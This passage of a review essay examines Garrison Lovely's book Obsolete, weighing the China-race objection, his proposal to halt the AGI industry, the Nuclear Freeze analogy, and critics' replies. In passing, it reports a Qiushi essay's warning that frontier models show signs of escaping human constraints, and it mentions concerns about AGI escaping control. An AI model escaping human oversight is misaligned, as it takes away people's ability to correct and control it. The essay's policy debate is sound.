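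Lovely's word "cynically" is harder to support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how a national commission "stacked with industry insiders" warned of China's progress in 2021 and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The insiders had something to gain, but they may also have believed the warning. Michael Kuiken, another member of the commission that Lovely criticized, seems sincere. He told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the US to be the first mover. Three months later, The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying he assumed that China's best AI was "behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times." No evidence could change such an assumption, so it is a poor basis for policy even when it is sincere.

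### Would restraint hand China the lead?

One can argue against Lovely without claiming that China has a secret project. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China had excellent engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilize them. He thought computing power would probably decide the competition, and that the US and its allies had a substantial advantage in it. Anthropic warns that this lead could disappear. It describes one scenario for 2028 in which democracies are far ahead, and another in which the Chinese Communist Party competes near the frontier because Washington failed to tighten controls on chips. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

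In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted rather than shown that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He argues that a slightly better model doesn't obviously give a country military dominance, and that factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asks how China would react if the US gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

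How far the US can slow down AI development without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one. Safety rules that reduced that advantage by a few percent would hardly matter. But Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's best models trailed America's by "several months or more," so a complete American stop lasting a year could well erase the lead. Chinese labs might slow down too, since Anthropic says they copy American models by distillation (training their own models on the American models' answers), but they wouldn't stop. The China objection is therefore a strong argument against an American stop that China doesn't join, but a weak one against safety rules.

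But China might join. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says that people often tell him in discussions of AI safety that America can't slow down because China won't. He has heard industry insiders admit that they aren't experts on China and then use this argument to defend American strategy.

At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards on AI while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later, the two governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They had also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These agreements count against the idea that the race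 is beyond anyone's control, but they don't oblige either country to slow down.

Other events fit Lovely's picture of mutual suspicion. When American companies proposed pacing AI development, China called it a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported. China seems to be guarding a strategic asset, but the draft is weak evidence of whether it is trying to build AGI first.

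The best evidence that Chinese leaders might accept limits came in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An essay doesn't bind the government, and leaders who fear losing control of AI may still fear losing the race more. But the essay gives reason to doubt that China would refuse to slow down, and it supports Lovely's complaint that Americans have been too quick to assume it would.

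## What does the book want done, and how have readers responded?

Lovely wants the companies to stop building the Obsoleting Machine and the public to decide whether they may ever start again. When he laid out the dangers of machines that fully replace human labor, he writes, stopping seemed the only adequate answer. But that was "anathema" to the people he needed to convince, so he first looked for milder proposals, such as "Build a pause button," that wouldn't get him written off as naive.

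A pause button usually refers to legal and technical means of halting AI development that are prepared in advance but not yet used. It is easy to support because supporters don't have to say when to use it. Lovely came to think that by trying to impress "Very Serious People" he had failed to be serious himself. He also decided that those in charge won't do what is needed "unless enough of us demand it of them." An expert can recommend a pause button to an official, but Lovely was now addressing the public, and a mass movement needs a simpler demand.

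He still had to persuade himself that stopping was possible. The history of the Nuclear Freeze movement and the sudden growth of public concern about AI convinced him. He now calls stopping "ambitious, but eminently achievable."

### What would stop, and what could continue

On McKenzie's podcast, Lovely said he would stop the AGI industry because it is "dangerous and democratically illegitimate." If the industry later wanted to build a machine that could replace all labor, it would have to win the public's agreement and then show that the machine was safe enough. The stop would have no end date, but it need not be permanent. Unlike a pause button, which lets companies continue until somebody makes the case for halting them, Lovely's proposal would require the companies to make the case for resuming.

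Lovely wants more AI like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thinks even people who hate AI would approve of AlphaFold if somebody explained it to them, and he has heard a host of the left-wing podcast *Chapo Trap House* speak well of AI for science. He believes people reject AI wholesale because the only options they can see are "go fast" and "stop".

McKenzie replied that AlphaFold and the spread of biological weapons "are the same picture." A system that predicts how proteins behave could help somebody design a harmful one and order it from a laboratory that doesn't check what it makes. McKenzie and Lovely both still want the medical research. But Lovely distinguishes AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, and McKenzie's example shows that AI that helps workers can also be dangerous. Governments would need rules for scientific tools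 even after a complete stop to AGI.

A law could probably distinguish AlphaFold from an attempt at AGI by the computing power involved. DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold in about eleven days on 128 processor cores, while companies have trained leading language models for months on tens of thousands of chips. The products in between are harder to classify. Lovely praised Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst who uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build searchable databases about the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees union elections. Workers can use these databases to organize. But Anthropic is part of the Obsoleting Project. Lovely's words to McKenzie could mean stopping only more capable models or stopping the whole AGI industry. The first would let Bruenig keep his tool and Anthropic keep much of its business, while the second might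 take the tool away.

He has given less detail about enforcement. OR Books promises "a plan for deciding its future democratically," but neither the publisher's description nor Lovely's preorder announcement explains the plan, which is presumably in the book's last three chapters. He hasn't said publicly whether consent would mean an act of Congress, a referendum or something else. Nor has he said whether only Americans would have to consent, though a machine built in California could take the jobs of call center workers in Manila. He also hasn't said who would find and inspect the large data centers and penalize companies that cheated. If the United States stopped and China didn't, the plan would face the objection about losing the lead.

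His remarks on regulation suggest which institutions he has in mind. He told McKenzie, citing Mark MacCarthy's book *Regulating Digital Industries*, that for almost 150 years the US government created expert agencies to regulate new industries such as railroads, radio and drugs. Software arrived in the 1970s, just as deregulation began, and never got one. But such an agency normally supervises an industry that continues to operate, so it would suit the AI that Lovely wants to keep better than the AI he wants to stop. His comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels fits the AI he wants to stop more closely. He thinks their harms are inherent in the product, and that a society could reasonably prohibit such an industry, more or less.

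Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban in Congress. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, the libertarian magazine Reason described these provisions under a headline objecting that the ban would criminalize today's AI. Lovely's proposal faces a similar drafting problem. To protect jobs, a ban has to cover systems short of superintelligence, because a machine that did every office job as well as an average employee would be most of the way to an Obsoleting Machine without being superintelligent. The less capable the systems it covers, the more products already in use it would include. Casar has since called a narrower ban,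 on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### AI reform

Lovely calls his own position AI reform. According to Jacobin's review, he sorts the debate in the book into worriers, accelerationists and critics, much the same camps as in his 2024 cover story, and adds reformers as a fourth.

| Position | View of the technology | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | AGI is possible and will bring enormous benefits | Build it as fast as possible |
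| Worriers (AI safety) | AGI is possible and could be catastrophic | Restrain it and make it safe |
| Critics (AI skeptics) | AGI is far off or impossible, and talk of it is hype | Restrain the industry for the harm it does now |
| Reformers | Today's methods work, but the wrong people are pointing them at the wrong things | Stop the Obsoleting Project and put AI to better uses |

Reformers agree with worriers that the danger is real and with critics that the companies are already doing harm, and they trace both to the same causes. A critic who thinks AGI is impossible has no particular reason to ban it, so Lovely has to persuade critics that it might be possible before he can recruit them to stop it. He told McKenzie that people on the left distrust Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and that this distrust carries over to the technology. He asks them to separate the question of whether AI is good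 for the world from the question of whether it is capable.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has convinced itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore all at once. Lovely is up against this attitude, but he is more hopeful. He said that since Sanders began to treat existential risk as a serious idea, the most prominent leftists have been taking it more seriously than anyone. He may be right about the leaders, but the movement may not have followed them.

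Lovely criticizes AI safety for its "narrow focus on technical solutions." This is unfair to a good part of the field. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, organized an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. The same year, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, a demand at least as drastic as Lovely's.

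The two men differ more in their reasons. If somebody proved that AGI couldn't escape human control, Yudkowsky's main objection would be gone, but Lovely would still want to know whether the public had agreed to a machine that could take its jobs. Lovely presented the book to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety write, in *Help me launch Obsolete*. He warned readers there that it was "not orthodox AI safety translated for a lay audience" and asked them to criticize it in public so he could improve the ideas.

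Reform is also an attempt to build a coalition, and AI has already produced some unlikely ones. In the book's examples, which Jacobin's review repeats, Musk has sided with the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen, and Steve Bannon has agreed with Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. People with such different politics could agree on a stop more easily than on any particular use of AI afterward, which is one practical argument for Lovely's simple demand. For the same reason, a movement that won the democratic decision he wants could split over it.

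### The Nuclear Freeze

The final chapter covers the Nuclear Freeze, an American movement of the early 1980s. Lovely credits it with getting President Ronald Reagan "to about-face on arms control." The movement grew out of a short appeal that Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, wrote in 1980. She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, in a way that each could verify.

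On June 12, 1982, as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. Ten states held referendums on a nuclear freeze that year, and voters in nine of them approved it. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected one in October by 58 to 40.

Reagan opposed the freeze, and in March 1983 he urged evangelical Christians to reject it in the same speech in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire." By January 1984 he was talking about the two countries' common interest in peace. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which their countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

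Historians disagree about how much of this the movement caused. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives much of the credit to antinuclear protest in America and Europe. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), also dates the change to about January 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, but she emphasizes Reagan's own alarm about nuclear war. A NATO exercise in November 1983 had frightened Soviet officials, some of whom may have thought it was cover for a real attack. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so his change was smaller. Other accounts credit Gorbachev or the American military buildup.

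The freeze movement probably made arms control more attractive to Reagan, who already disliked the bomb, but he still needed a Soviet leader who would sign an agreement. This is a weaker claim than Lovely's, which is that the movement turned Reagan around. Walter Mondale supported a freeze in 1984 and lost 49 states to Reagan, but that doesn't settle how much influence the movement had. Presidents often adopt part of a popular demand so that their opponents can't win with it, and Reagan gave his conciliatory speech at the start of that election year.

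The movement also never got its freeze. New American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until about 1986. This history may still support Lovely's case, since a campaign that asks for a complete stop can be worthwhile even if it wins something smaller. But he says that only stopping is adequate, and by that standard the Freeze failed. It was also slow. Seven years passed between Forsberg's appeal and the treaty, while AI, by METR's measure, improved enormously in less than one year.

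The comparison works best on rivalry. Opponents of the freeze warned that America would fall behind the Soviet Union, and opponents of an AI stop now say the same about China. Forsberg answered by proposing a mutual, verifiable freeze, and a stop on AGI could take the same form. It would have one advantage over her freeze, because nobody has an Obsoleting Machine yet and so no country would have to trust a rival that already had thousands of them.

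Verification would be harder, though. Inspectors can count missiles and watch them being cut up. Large data centers are easy to find, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a data center's chips are running a model for customers or training a more powerful one.

The public's interests are different too. Voters who supported the freeze didn't have to give up anything they used at work. Lovely told McKenzie that in polls, people who use AI say it is good for them personally but bad for the world. Their willingness to march against AI may depend on whether they could keep the tools they have, and this is the least developed part of his proposal.

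### Reviews and endorsements

Publishers Weekly, a magazine for the book trade, called *Obsolete* "a disquieting debut" with enough evidence to make "even enthusiastic AI boosters want to burn their electronics." The review is independent, but these quotations come from Lovely's website for the book, which joins fragments of the review with ellipses and may leave out any reservations the reviewer had.

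The Jacobin review is longer and more useful. Jacobin's page credits it to Lovely himself, which must be a mistake, since the text discusses him in the third person. Lovely's website credits it to Christopher Webb. Webb thinks the book takes apart the existing camps "very successfully in most cases" and offers "some sensible ideas" about what to do. Jacobin has an interest in the book, having published both the cover story that led to it and, three weeks after the review, an extract.

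Webb also describes a harm that the wage argument leaves out. A friend of his, a software engineer, dreads hearing colleagues ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" Webb explains in Jacobin that the friend minds no longer being treated as an authority by his colleagues, though he doesn't mind getting a good solution within minutes. The friend still has his job, so his loss wouldn't show up in employment figures.

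Marina Bolotnikova interviewed Lovely for Vox in a piece published on September 15, 2026. Its headline, "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other," is close to the case for AI reform. She calls Lovely one of the smartest thinkers on how to conceptualize AI's risks to humanity and says he "transcends the warring tribes."

Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, published two essays in late July that Lovely's site lists as press coverage: "Big Tech's War on Human Achievement" in Compact, where he is an editor at large, and "The End of Vocation" in The Free Press. Both titles are about what work means more than what it pays. The Free Press is politically far from Jacobin, so Lovely's theme has some appeal outside the left. But Conti also endorsed the book, calling it "easily the most important book in the world right now" in his blurb.

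The other endorsers include the broadcaster Krystal Ball, Luke Kemp, and Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. The book's OR Books page also quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who calls Lovely "exactly what the Left needs." Publishers collect blurbs from people who are likely to be enthusiastic, and Lovely joked that his early reviewers were an "unbiased panel" of people he knows. In a more restrained blurb, Daron Acemoğlu agrees that Silicon Valley's choices should worry everyone but doesn't endorse a stop. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, hosted Lovely for its October 13 podcast episode, *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*, which shows interest in the book but isn't a review of it.

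### Objections and Lovely's replies

The most detailed public challenge to Lovely from someone friendly to AI came from McKenzie, who has spent his career in software. They agree more than one might expect. McKenzie has "slightly more than zero worry" about human extinction from AI in the near term, and he wants society to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on the risk, a thousand to ten thousand times what he thinks it spends now. But he doubts that anybody can "just turn it off" now, and he thinks doing so would have downsides. He points out that society didn't abandon medicine because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and he regrets that it nearly abandoned nuclear energy after a few accidents.

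The thalidomide example supports Lovely's argument about as much as it supports McKenzie's. In 1962, after the disaster, Congress required drug companies to prove that a drug was effective before selling it, in addition to showing that it was safe. Lovely asks AI companies for something similar. But a drug company can test its product on a few thousand volunteers, and there is no obvious equivalent for a machine that replaces everyone's labor.

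McKenzie also doubts that Washington understands AI well enough to regulate it, and he suspects that some would-be regulators just want "hammers" to hit the technology industry with. Lovely answered that the politicians who regulated nuclear power didn't understand fission very well either, but they called in experts and nuclear power became very safe. In a note to the transcript, McKenzie replied that for about 40 years the regulator had behaved almost as if it wanted to stop nuclear power. That is a serious complaint for anyone who wants the industry to grow. It should trouble Lovely less in the case of AGI, but it is a good reason to worry about what such a regulator would do to the next AlphaFold.

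A Hoover Institution essay calls it misleading to set humans against machines, and treats Lovely as the counterpart of Amodei, who once wrote of "machines of loving grace." The essay appeared before the book did and cites only the book's title. Lovely's enthusiasm for AlphaFold is a fair answer to the charge that he is simply against machines, although a subtitle about a "Race to Replace Us" invites that charge. The essay also argues that wide use of AI "is already a fact," which is a better argument against abolishing AI than against stopping work on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

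People who dislike AI often say that nobody asked for it, and its defenders reply that chatbots are among the fastest-growing consumer products ever. Lovely thinks both sides have a point. He told McKenzie that people choose to use chatbots, but nobody asked for Google's Gemini to flash at them inside their documents with no way to turn it off. Much of the AI that people encounter without choosing to is scams and low-quality content. This answer takes the skeptics' complaint seriously without accepting that the technology is useless, but it is less likely to persuade skeptics who think AGI is impossible. They may see a campaign against the Obsoleting Machine as free advertising for the companies that promise to build it.
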